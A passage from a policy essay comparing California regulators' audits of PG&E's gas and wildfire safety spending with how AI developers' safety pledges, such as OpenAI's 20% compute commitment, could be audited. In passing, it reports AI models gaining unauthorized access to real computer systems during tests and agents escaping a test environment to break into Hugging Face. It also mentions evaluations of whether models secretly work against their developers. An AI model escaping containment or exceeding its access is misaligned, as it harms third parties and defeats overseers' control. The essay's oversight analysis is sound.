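The Division of Ratepayer Advocates raised a similar problem in PG&E's rate case for 1993. It compared PG&E's forecasts for the replacement program with what the company had spent since 1988, and concluded that PG&E had consistently collected more for operating and maintenance costs than it spent. PG&E had applied none of the excess to later work, so the division called it a windfall for shareholders and wanted customers to get it back. It also proposed cutting the program's 1993 expenses by about $2.95 million, with further cuts in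 later years if PG&E underspent again.

PG&E answered that it had replaced more pipe than expected in 1991 and that the division had cited no evidence of overcollection. PG&E also expected costs to rise as crews moved into dense neighborhoods such as Chinatown. The division's figures included unusually cheap work in San Francisco's Marina District, where the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake had already closed the streets.

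In the CPUC's *First Interim Opinion* (1992), the commissioners sided with PG&E, approved the full amount it had requested for the program, and expressed their "fervent hope that PG&E actually spends the money on this program".

The commissioners were stricter about other work in the same decision. PG&E wanted $2.5 million more to repair levees around its gas storage field on McDonald Island. Customers had already paid about $13 million for repairs that PG&E had expected to finish by 1991. The commissioners agreed that the field benefited customers but refused the money, partly because they suspected PG&E would push harder for state funds if its shareholders were at risk. They also cut $1.6 million from a gas meter protection program that overlapped with the pipe program.

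PG&E had made a stronger case for the pipes than for the levees. The commissioners also reasoned that because they wanted the pipes replaced quickly, authorizing less than PG&E said it needed would be unreasonable. That reasoning protects the most important safety programs from cuts, even if the utility has a record of underspending on them.

Because the decision expressed only a hope that PG&E would spend the money, and did not require it, an auditor who found that PG&E had spent none could have reported the variance but not a violation of the decision.

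After the San Bruno explosion, the CPUC (2011) calculated that PG&E had spent $183 million less on its pipe replacement program from 1987 through 1999 than the CPUC had granted. That total does not show how much of the shortfall came after 1992. PG&E (2011) noted that it had also spent $107 million on the program in 1985 and 1986, which it had not requested in the previous rate case. Counting that money would reduce the shortfall to $76 million. But the CPUC had funded some pipe replacement before it approved the program, so customers may already have paid for part of the $107 million.

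### A condition, in 2007

In PG&E's 2007 rate case, the Commission approved a settlement that gave the program substantially more money, on the condition that PG&E spend all of it on the program. If PG&E spent less, it would have to explain why in its next rate case. The CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division quotes the Commission's warning that "absent a compelling explanation, we may impose a disallowance".

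This condition is much easier to audit than a stated hope because it names a program, so an auditor needs only the amount the settlement provided and the program's recorded cost. It also makes PG&E responsible for explaining any shortfall. But the Commission did not define a "compelling" explanation, and it said only that it might act.

The 2007 condition came up in the San Bruno case, but it concerned gas distribution and did not require PG&E to replace transmission lines like the one that exploded. PG&E had moved its transmission pipe into a separate program in 2000.

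No known order carried out the threat. In PG&E's 2011 rate case, the Commission required reports on the safety of its distribution pipelines. The first, PG&E's *Gas Distribution Pipeline Safety Report* (2011), covers projects and inspection plans and has an appendix on "imputed regulatory values". The parties had settled almost all of that rate case. They may have allowed for a shortfall when they negotiated the total, but the total would not show whether they did.

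A condition based only on dollars spent can also be too easy to meet. PG&E reported spending $89 million more than its imputed targets on transmission pipeline safety and maintenance from 2000 through 2010. In the same years, it replaced far fewer miles of transmission pipe than the original program called for.

### Refusing to pay for the same work twice

The disallowance the Commission threatened in 2007 came from an existing rule about deferred work. In 2000 (D.00-02-046), the Commission held that it would be unjust to make customers "pay a second time for activities explicitly authorized by the Commission in the past". Its warning against deferred maintenance in PG&E's 2003 rate case (D.04-05-055) is consistent with that rule. The utility can still change its priorities, but it may have to pay for the postponed work itself.

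For the rule to apply, a challenger has to show that the Commission funded a specific activity, that the utility did not complete it, and that the utility is now asking for money for the same activity. The first point can be the hardest to show after a settlement, because the Commission may not have "explicitly authorized" any particular activity.

The Commission used the rule to refuse Southern California Edison $1.4 million in annual expenses and $3.4 million in capital for pole maintenance that the company had deferred, according to the CPUC's *Opinion Authorizing Pacific Gas and Electric Company's General Rate Case Revenue Requirement* (2007).

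PG&E faced the same objection in its 2007 case. It requested $791,000 to deal with lead paint and PCBs (a group of toxic chemicals) at its hydroelectric plants. TURN pointed out that customers had already funded this work in the 2003 case. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| 2003–2005 | Forecast | Spent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead paint and PCBs | 4.5 | 2.1 | −2.4 |
| Other environmental compliance | 30.0 | 33.3 | +3.3 |
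| Both | 34.5 | 35.4 | +0.9 |

PG&E argued that it had spent the lead paint money, and more, on other environmental work. It said that under TURN's reasoning, a utility could never reschedule work as priorities changed.

The Commission rejected that defense. It found that PG&E had received money for the activity and was requesting it again, so customers should not pay. It made no separate deduction of $791,000 because the settlement had already reduced PG&E's request for running its power plants by $6.4 million, which the Commission concluded was large enough to include a full disallowance.

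That conclusion makes it impossible to tell whether the rule cost PG&E anything. The parties had negotiated one reduction to resolve many disputes, and they might have agreed on the same $6.4 million even if nobody had mentioned lead paint. A separate cut would have lowered rates by about $791,000 a year for four years, or $3.2 million in total, which is more than the $2.4 million PG&E had left unspent.

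In the same decision, the Commission accepted an argument similar to the one it had rejected. TURN wanted to remove $1.94 million for hydroelectric work that PG&E would have to postpone because federal licenses were late. The Commission kept the money in, reasoning that PG&E would eventually incur those costs and also faced two unforeseen projects costing at least $15 million. This offset one future cost against another, since customers had not yet paid for the postponed work. It is therefore consistent with the Commission's earlier ruling that PG&E could not use past overspending to justify charging customers again for work they had already funded.

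The rule applies only if the utility asks for the money again. If a utility collects money for an inspection program, skips the inspections and then drops the program, it keeps the money unless the Commission ordered otherwise in advance.

### Accounts that send unspent money back

A one-way balancing account is such an arrangement. The 2007 settlement continued the one for PG&E's tree trimming.

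Suppose rates provide $150 million a year for tree trimming and a utility spends $140 million, $155 million and $145 million over three years. If the account settles every year, customers get back $10 million for the first year and $5 million for the third, while shareholders absorb the $5 million overrun in the second. If the account settles once at the end, the utility has more room to reschedule work, but the overrun offsets part of the underspending and customers get back $10 million instead of $15 million.

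The auditor mainly has to check whether the costs in the account belong there, and no longer has to ask why the utility underspent or whether its explanation was good enough. In the example, the utility could avoid its first refund by charging $10 million of other work to tree trimming. The auditor therefore has to test invoices and timesheets. Crowe found PG&E's procedures for recording time inadequate.

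Even with honest records, a utility whose crews trim fewer trees at a higher price can spend the full amount and owe customers nothing.

The Commission does not use these accounts for every uncertain cost. In the 2007 case, PG&E forecast $2.757 million for certain federal fees, although the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had not required utilities to pay them since 2003. TURN proposed a balancing account, but the Commission refused and told PG&E to report its actual payments in the next rate case. That report could improve the next forecast, but it would not refund customers for fees that PG&E never owed.

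PG&E had collected $2.1 billion to retire and remove old equipment but had not yet spent it. The Commission ordered PG&E to record the money in its accounts as a regulatory liability, meaning an obligation to customers. The order did not refund the money, but it made the unspent amount visible and harder for PG&E to treat as its own.

New York's utility commission uses a "downward-only" reconciliation for capital spending by Con Edison, the utility that serves New York City. The reconciliation compares the plant a utility has in service with the plant assumed in its rates. If the utility built less, it owes customers the related revenue, but if it built more, customers pay nothing extra until the next rate case. In the earlier example of $20 million in missing pipe, the utility would owe customers the whole $8.16 million it had collected over four years.

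Downward-only reconciliation removes the short-run profit from skipping capital work, and total plant is relatively easy to audit. But a commission that checks only the total could miss that a utility built an office instead of a pipeline. To protect safety work, the commission would have to set a separate target for each safety program.

### The San Bruno penalty

After the San Bruno explosion, Hagan (2013), in *Reply Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division*, recommended that PG&E's shareholders fund $2.25 billion of gas safety improvements as the company's penalty. Hagan, who directed the Commission's safety division, opposed a traditional fine because the money would go to the state's General Fund and would not make the pipelines safer. He chose $2.25 billion because a report by Overland suggested that a larger penalty could damage PG&E's finances and make its system less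 safe.

Other parties wanted a fine as well. Most of their proposals relied on PG&E's Pipeline Safety Enhancement Plan, its program for testing and replacing old pipelines.

| Party | Work paid for by shareholders | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | $2.25 billion | None |
| City of San Bruno | Both phases of the pipeline plan | $1.25 billion |
| City and County of San Francisco | A large part of $2.25 billion | The remainder |
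| Division of Ratepayer Advocates | $1.989 billion, the first phase of the plan | $550 million |
| TURN | The first phase of the plan | At least $670 million |

In April 2015, the Commission ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay for $850 million of gas transmission safety work and about $50 million of other safety remedies (D.15-04-024). They also had to pay a $300 million fine and give gas customers a $400 million bill credit.

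Those parts add up to $1.6 billion, but the headline of the Oil & Gas Journal's *California PUC fines PG&E record $1.4 billion for pipeline violations* (2015) gives a lower total. The article reports that the penalty was $200 million more than the Commission's administrative law judges had proposed, so the $1.4 billion in the headline is probably the judges' figure, used by mistake.

The Commission also reported a total of more than $2.2 billion, which includes costs it had refused to let PG&E recover in an earlier decision. That implies earlier disallowances of a little over $600 million. Hagan had put the amount disallowed in the Commission's 2012 decision on the pipeline plan at $800 million, which would bring the total to $2.4 billion. For the 2015 decision alone, $1.6 billion is the safest figure, and just over half of it was for pipeline work.

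### How the $850 million worked

The Commission had to divide the $850 million between expense and capital. It applied the split in the budgets it had approved for the pipeline plan in 2013 and 2014, which were 81% capital. This gave $688.5 million of capital and $161.5 million of expense. *Decision Regarding $850 Million Penalty Allocation for Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (Dudney, 2016) describes the accounting. Dudney, an administrative law judge, drafted the decision, and the Commission adopted this split in the final version (D.16-12-010).

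The Commission removed the $161.5 million of expenses from what customers would pay in the years PG&E was expected to incur them. It permanently excluded the $688.5 million of capital from the rate base, so customers would never pay for depreciation or a return on it. Customers benefit from this exclusion gradually. If all the plant entered service at once, with the 40-year life and 8% return used in the earlier examples, customers would save about $72 million in the first year and about $1.8 billion over 40 years, before discounting.

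PG&E had to record the work in a separate account, with one part for expense and another for capital. For each program, it could count only the lesser of what it spent and what the Commission had authorized, so overspending on one program could not make up for underspending on another. If PG&E spent less than $161.5 million on the expense programs, it had to add the difference to its capital obligation.

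Under this rule, PG&E's capital obligation rose by $10.3 million because it spent that much less than required on casings, the protective pipes around some sections of gas line. By the end of 2018, PG&E had met its total expense obligation but had completed its obligations for only 15 of 21 capital programs. It still owed about $30 million of work, about 4% of the capital obligation. The unfinished programs included work to protect pipes at earthquake faults and water crossings and to address internal corrosion.

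In March 2019, PG&E asked the Commission to let it count spending on another safety program, on which it had already spent more than authorized. The Commission refused in 2020 and told PG&E to raise the issue in a different proceeding. PG&E concluded that it had no authority to record more work in the account before its 2023 rate case, and in that case it proposed a way to settle the obligation.

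PG&E's *Information-Only Submittal Regarding $850 Million Shareholder Penalty Annual Accounting Report* (2023) shows that the obligation was still outstanding eight years after the Commission imposed it. PG&E described the filing as its report for 2021 but attached the one for 2019, probably because it had recorded nothing since. Other parties could not formally protest the filing, and the Energy Division accepted it.

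The separate account made the missing $30 million easy to find. Finding it would have been almost impossible if PG&E had mixed the penalty work with its other pipeline spending. But the Commission had set no clear procedure to follow if PG&E didn't finish the work on time.

### Is the spending additional?

A utility that pays a penalty by doing safety work might count work it was going to do anyway. Hagan proposed not counting any expense that the Commission had already approved for recovery from customers, or any legal fees, payments to victims or administrative costs. He also wanted independent auditors, chosen by the safety staff and paid by PG&E's shareholders, to check all the spending.

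PG&E agreed to pay for audits but wanted the auditors to follow the federal government's auditing standards. Hagan objected that those standards were designed for auditing governments. But Crowe later used the same standards in its wildfire audit of PG&E for the state.

Under the Commission's more precise test, PG&E could count only work whose cost the Commission would otherwise have let it recover from customers. PG&E would have to pay separately for any work it chose to do without the Commission's approval.

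This test shows that the $850 million was an additional cost to shareholders. The Commission first decided how much customers would have paid for PG&E's pipeline work, then subtracted the penalty from that amount. An auditor can check the subtraction by comparing the rates before and after it, and can check the capital by confirming that the excluded projects never appear in the rate base.

By the same test, however, the penalty probably did not pay for much additional safety work, because customers would have funded the projects if shareholders had not. Hagan's own estimate also suggests this, because he thought PG&E needed to spend $3 billion to $4 billion to make its gas system safe, whoever paid for it. His $2.25 billion would have covered 56% to 75% of that, and customers would probably have paid for most of the rest. The penalty may have helped the Commission approve more work without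 raising bills as much, but showing this would require evidence of what it would have approved otherwise.

The Commission could instead have required PG&E to do projects that were not in its rate case. That might have produced more safety work, but PG&E would have had a reason to leave useful projects out of its forecast and offer them later as part of the penalty. The Commission would also have been ordering work it had not found worth funding.

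The 2020 wildfire settlement (D.20-05-019) is a clearer case of a penalty that changed who paid. PG&E agreed to absorb more than $1.8 billion of wildfire-related costs instead of recovering them from customers. Some of those costs were for work already completed, including inspections in 2019. Shareholders lost money they might otherwise have recovered, but the penalty did not make those inspections more thorough.

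An auditor checking this settlement has to show that customers would have paid the costs if PG&E had not agreed to give up recovering them. If customers would not have paid those costs anyway, the penalty is smaller than it looks, as TURN argued when PG&E applied part of it to disputed inspection costs.

It is even harder to show that wildfire work is additional, because there may be no stable forecast to compare it with. In its 2019 wildfire plan, PG&E estimated that the year's work would cost between about $1.69 billion and $2.31 billion, according to an audit published by the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety. If a regulator had ordered $500 million of additional work that year, PG&E could have spent $2.31 billion and claimed compliance without doing anything beyond its original plan.

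### The case against earmarks

All of these orders limit how a utility can move money, and those that make it return unspent money also weaken its incentive to save. Managers may spend what is left of the budget at year-end on work of little value, since leaving it unspent brings no benefit and may lead the Commission to approve less next time.

Earmarks can also send money to the wrong place, as PG&E's mileage targets for tree work did. The San Bruno account was similarly rigid, because PG&E received no credit for extra spending on one safety program while it still owed money on another. A flexible rule would have served the public better if that extra work reduced risk more than the unfinished projects would have.

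The Commission had reviewed the original list, but nobody had shown that PG&E's substitute was better. A utility that wants to substitute one safety project for another can compare how much each is expected to reduce risk and ask for approval first. This takes time, so it suits a large planned program better than emergency repairs.

Losing the incentive to save also matters less for some work, such as inspections. Inspections may cost less because the inspectors worked more efficiently or because they looked less carefully. This is harder to judge than whether a utility paid less for the same standard product, such as a replacement transformer. Giving up some efficiency may be worthwhile if it removes a reward for finding fewer defects.

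A commission could also base refunds on unfinished work instead of unspent money. In the earlier example, the commission authorized $100 million to inspect one million poles. Under a unit-based account, the utility would return $100 for every pole it did not inspect and keep any other savings.

| Poles inspected | Spent | Refund under a one-way account | Refund under a unit-based account | Kept under a unit-based account |
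|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $90 million | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| 900,000 | $90 million | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| 900,000 | $81 million | $19 million | $10 million | $9 million |

The first utility keeps its savings because it did all the work for less, while the second spent the same amount but keeps nothing. This arrangement addresses much of the objection about efficiency, but the utility would gain $100 from every inspection it reported and did not perform, and it would still profit from hurried inspections. A commission using this kind of account would therefore need to recheck a random sample of poles in the field.

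## What the utility record implies for checking AI developers' safety commitments

A utility commission can order a refund for every pole a company fails to inspect, because the commission approved the number of poles and can demand the company's records. AI developers also announce resources for safety, but they choose the amounts themselves and keep their records private. An auditor would still want to know what resources a developer promised, what it used, what work it did, and whether it would have done that work anyway.

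### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, created a research team called Superalignment. The team's goal was to find, within four years, ways to control "superintelligence", meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips used to train and run AI models.

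An auditor can identify the baseline and purpose of the commitment from this wording. The baseline is the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount does not grow as the company buys more chips. The purpose is superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI described as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. But the announcement gave no figure for the secured compute, no unit of measurement and no yearly schedule.

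OpenAI also did not reserve the compute for the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work and reported that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to Kahn, the team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between those reviews. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

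Tech Brew, summarizing an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. An old chip does less work than a new one, so an auditor who counted only chips would miss the difference, just as a count of total miles assessed would have hidden most of PG&E's move away from in-line inspection.

These reports are good evidence that the team received little compute. They do not prove that OpenAI broke its pledge, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams' work could count toward it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last plan, 1% to 2% in the first year would have been on schedule. However, OpenAI dissolved the team, which it had called its main bet, and has published no known schedule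 for the remaining compute.

### How the terms changed

In July 2024, five senators sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it would honor the pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it would, over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Chief executive Sam Altman then restated the commitment in a post that NDTV reproduced, but the terms differed each time.

| | Share of what | For what | Over what period |
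|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| OpenAI's reply, July 2024 | Compute it had secured | AI safety across the company | Multiple years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

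OpenAI had a fair point that it never promised all the compute to one team. But the 2023 announcement allowed many teams to work on one subject, and the 2024 versions widened this to any safety subject. OpenAI could then count the ChatGPT safety work it had described as separate in 2023. In a utility case, a challenger would argue that those costs were not incremental.

The senators' letter also made it easy for OpenAI to avoid giving a number. If the company planned to honor its pledge, the senators asked it to describe the steps it was taking. They asked what percentage of its compute went to safety research only if it did not plan to honor the pledge. OpenAI said it was upholding the commitment and gave no figure for the compute used so far. TURN had to ask PG&E several rounds of questions before it got more than answers like this.

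### One amount of compute, three baselines

In an invented example, a developer with 100,000 chips pledges 20% of its compute to safety. Three years later, it has 400,000 chips of the same kind, and its safety researchers use 30,000 of them throughout the year. At the start of that year, managers planned to give 160,000 chips to research and use the rest to serve customers.

| Baseline | Chips | 20% target | Safety share | Result |
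|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet at the pledge date | 100,000 | 20,000 | 30% | Kept, with 10,000 chips to spare |
| Planned research budget | 160,000 | 32,000 | 18.8% | Missed by 2,000 chips |
| Today's fleet | 400,000 | 80,000 | 7.5% | Missed by 50,000 chips |

The developer could truthfully say it had beaten its target by half, while a critic could say it had delivered less than 40% of what it promised.

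Another weakness of the planned budget is that managers control it. If they cut the research budget to 150,000 chips, the target falls to 30,000, and the developer keeps its pledge without giving safety researchers any more chips.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge measures the 20% against the compute it had when it made the pledge, which is the easiest baseline for a growing company to meet. Someone who remembers only that OpenAI promised "20% of its compute" will probably assume that means 20% of what it has today.

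The period can change the result as much as the baseline can. If a developer had 100,000 chips when it made the pledge, "20% over four years" could mean 20,000 chips running for all four years, which is 80,000 chip-years. It could also mean a fifth of one year's capacity spread over the period, which is 20,000 chip-years. If safety researchers used 1,000 chips in the first year, then 2,000, 5,000 and 12,000, their total of 20,000 chip-years would exactly meet the smaller target but be only a quarter of the larger one.

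### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a transfer of staff that had already happened. Its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses in April 2026. Anthropic said that roughly 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and that some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

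Anthropic published this on August 31, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported in the present tense that the company was temporarily reassigning 150 engineers. A reader could easily have mistaken an effort that was largely over for a new response to the incidents.

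The number of engineers also does not show how much work they did. If 150 people moved for one month, they supplied 12.5 engineer-years, and if they moved for three months, 37.5. Anthropic did not say how many engineers it had in total or how many went to each kind of work. The split matters because reliability work can include keeping a commercial product running, which Anthropic would have had to do anyway.

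Unlike PG&E, Anthropic said what had happened to its employees' routine work. It said its product teams had paused most new features, so the company apparently gave something up. An auditor could check this claim against Anthropic's product plans from before April.

The exit criteria are also more useful than the headcount because they depend on finished work. Anthropic did not list the criteria, but it listed results an auditor could test, such as setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

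Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had missed model evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. The incidents it disclosed in July happened in an outside organization's test environment. PG&E's tree crews had similarly worked in the wrong places in 2020. An audit of Anthropic's staffing could have confirmed that all 150 engineers had moved and still not revealed that the effort had missed these evaluations.

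### Newer commitments

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said afterward that it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The statement includes no starting level or amount, so an auditor has nothing to compare with OpenAI's later spending.

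Constantin (2026) reported a more specific figure that August in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The figure resembles the 2023 pledge but measures added compute rather than a share of the total. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100 units of ordinary work, it takes 20 out of 120, or about 17% of the total. Its share of the whole fleet would be smaller still if OpenAI monitors only some of its work. Monitoring is also part of operating models safely, whereas the 2023 pledge was for solving a research problem. Under Altman's 2024 wording, OpenAI could still count monitoring toward its commitment.

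OpenAI's smallest commitment is the easiest to check. *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, from November 2026, promises $2 million to the research network of a children's rights coalition. An auditor could confirm the payment with both sides, then ask the network what research the money funded.

### How to write a pledge that an auditor can check

Harpster and O'Loughlin reached opposite conclusions about PG&E's spending because nobody had written down most of the authorized amounts. A developer can prevent a similar dispute by recording the baseline when it makes its pledge. It would need to state the number and type of chips, the date of the count, and the amount due each year. If the number of chips is a trade secret, the developer could give it to an outside auditor and publish only the yearly percentages.

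The promise and the company's internal records also need to use the same categories, unlike PG&E's wildfire plans and rate cases. A developer that pledges compute for superintelligence alignment needs a category with that name in the system it uses to allocate chips. It also needs written rules for borderline cases, such as training a model to follow instructions, which can make the model both safer and easier to sell. If the developer later changes the rules, it should recalculate the figures for earlier years.

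A developer should also report the work it did alongside the compute it used, since PG&E's animal-guard program used most of its money on a fraction of the sites. For each project, it could state what the researchers set out to learn, which experiments they ran, and what the company changed as a result. Before the year begins, it could also rank the risks it considers most serious, then later report how much of the work addressed each one.

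Someone with a reason to doubt the figures should be able to question them. TURN, for example, challenged far more of PG&E's wildfire costs than the accounting firm PG&E had hired did. For an AI developer, former safety researchers could do this, since they know how the company labels projects. A rival would have the expertise and the motive, but no developer would want to show a rival its compute records.

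A pledge also needs a consequence for breaking it, which the Commission's "fervent hope" of 1992 lacked. A developer could adapt the one-way account by giving any unused safety compute to outside researchers. In the invented example, a developer that had pledged 20% of its planned research budget would have to give them the use of 2,000 chips for a year. The developer could still avoid this by relabeling ordinary work as safety research, so the auditor would have to check a sample of the projects the developer counted.

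### What an auditor could see under current rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Fortune (2026). It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The frameworks describe how a company will prevent catastrophic harm, so a compute pledge in a blog post probably falls outside the law unless the company adds it to its framework.

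If a developer did so, outsiders could use the law. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing a coding model. Because OpenAI had published the framework, the group could compare the release with it. The accusation is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Those audits might not cover resources, because an auditor checking a framework of procedures would have little reason to ask how many chips the safety researchers received.

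The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also concerns procedures. OpenAI described its commitment under the accord as independent assessment of its "safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names the four organizations in its pilot. All four study how AI models behave and whether developers can control them. The table combines details from ITPro, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

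| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold some information |
| Goodfire | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
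| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |

(Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.)

OpenAI said assessors could receive saved versions of models, source code, data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and could talk to staff. Its list does not include budgets or compute allocations. METR might learn how much compute one training run uses, but it could not work out what share of compute goes to safety without the company's total.

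Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, argued that these limits undermine the assessors' independence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but agreed that the pilot falls short of the access Altman promised.

An auditor with the same access as employees might still be unable to settle the compute question. According to Kahn's source, even the Superalignment researchers were never told how to calculate the 20%. The auditor would need the records of the executives who divided up the compute.

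A compute audit could be more manageable than a safety investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor checking a compute pledge could instead start with quarterly totals for each project and then test a sample.

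### Where the comparison with utilities fails

PG&E's customers had paid for the safety work it forecast. No customer paid OpenAI a regulated rate for alignment research, so there is nobody to refund and no risk of charging people twice. Other people may still have relied on OpenAI's promise of compute. Its announcement invited researchers to apply for jobs on the new team, and some may have joined because of that promise.

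Laws against misleading the public are the closest substitute for a customer's claim. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state wins, developers would also have more reason to be careful about what they claim about their safety resources.

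The suit also shows the problem of getting access to records. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the state and would continue to.

PG&E had a stronger reason to answer TURN's questions than an AI developer that has made a voluntary pledge would have, because PG&E could lose its claim if it withheld evidence. The developer is not asking for anything, and staying silent may hurt it less than disclosing an embarrassing number. A government could change this by requiring proof before it awards a contract or lets a company advertise that it complies with an accord. Without such a requirement, the developer could still sign a contract that lets the auditor choose the sample and publish a list of refused requests.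 OpenAI's agreements with its assessors already include procedures for disputes and publication, so OpenAI could add compute records to those agreements.

No commission examined the 20% figure before OpenAI announced it, and no opponent had a chance to argue that it was too small. A committee of the developer's board could review a pledge and approve later changes. It would be a weaker check than a commission because its members have duties to the company, but it would create a record of why the terms changed.

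AI developers have no equivalent of the standard accounts that regulators prescribe for utilities. One company may count monitoring its products as "safety compute" while another may count only research, so their percentages are not comparable. Developers could agree on definitions through an industry body, or a state could set them.

Measuring compute should be easier than measuring most utility work. The software that assigns jobs to chips can log how long each job ran, whereas a tree contractor has to fill in a timesheet. But a person still decides whether to label a job as safety research, and PG&E's order tags had the same weakness.

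The work unit is the hardest thing to replace. One inspected pole is much like another, but one research project may change how a company trains its models while the company learns nothing from another that used the same compute. Some safety work does come in units. For about a month from April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those only after fixing them. An auditor could recheck a random sample of environments. This would be worthwhile because Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings.

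For open-ended research, the developer could publish a list of questions at the start of the year and report at the end which ones it had pursued or dropped. Failed experiments should count as work, because counting only successes would give researchers a reason to choose easy questions.

### Would audits discourage pledges?

A developer facing an audit might promise 5% instead of 20%, or promise nothing. Its lawyers would probably advise this, because a vague pledge brings good publicity without the risk of publicly missing a precise target.

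Smaller pledges would be a loss in some cases. The 20% figure made Leike's complaint about compute much stronger and gave the senators something specific to ask about. If OpenAI had promised only to take alignment seriously, Kahn would have had no number to compare with the team's compute.

But a large pledge helps researchers only if they receive the compute. If the New Yorker's figure is right, an audited 3% pledge that OpenAI kept would have given the Superalignment team more compute than it got. A smaller pledge would also have given people considering a job there a more accurate idea of what to expect.

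A state could avoid the problem by requiring every large developer to report its safety compute, whether or not it had made a pledge. California's utilities have to file annual spending reports whatever they promise, so they cannot avoid scrutiny by promising less. Developers would object that the figures could reveal their research plans to rivals. A regulator could receive the details in confidence and publish only broad categories, but outside critics would then have less to question.

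### Are resources the wrong thing to check?

The public wants safe AI systems, but a developer can use a lot of compute without making its systems safer. A compute quota could even do harm by favoring experiments that need many chips over research that needs few. Despite its limited compute, the Superalignment team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

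Priorities can also change for good reasons. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. Testing may have been the better use of the compute. The Commission's objection to PG&E's untested substitutes applies to OpenAI too, but OpenAI could answer it by explaining what it had moved and why it expected the new work to reduce risk more than the old.

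Checking results directly would be better if auditors could do it in time. But a long period without accidents is weak evidence of safety, as PG&E's defective pipe showed, and researchers cannot test their methods on a superintelligence that does not yet exist. Tests on current models are useful evidence, but a model may behave differently as it becomes more capable.

Auditing compute can therefore establish whether a company kept its commitment and whether its researchers had the resources to do the work. The assessors now entering OpenAI are better placed than an accountant to study whether that work made anyone safer.
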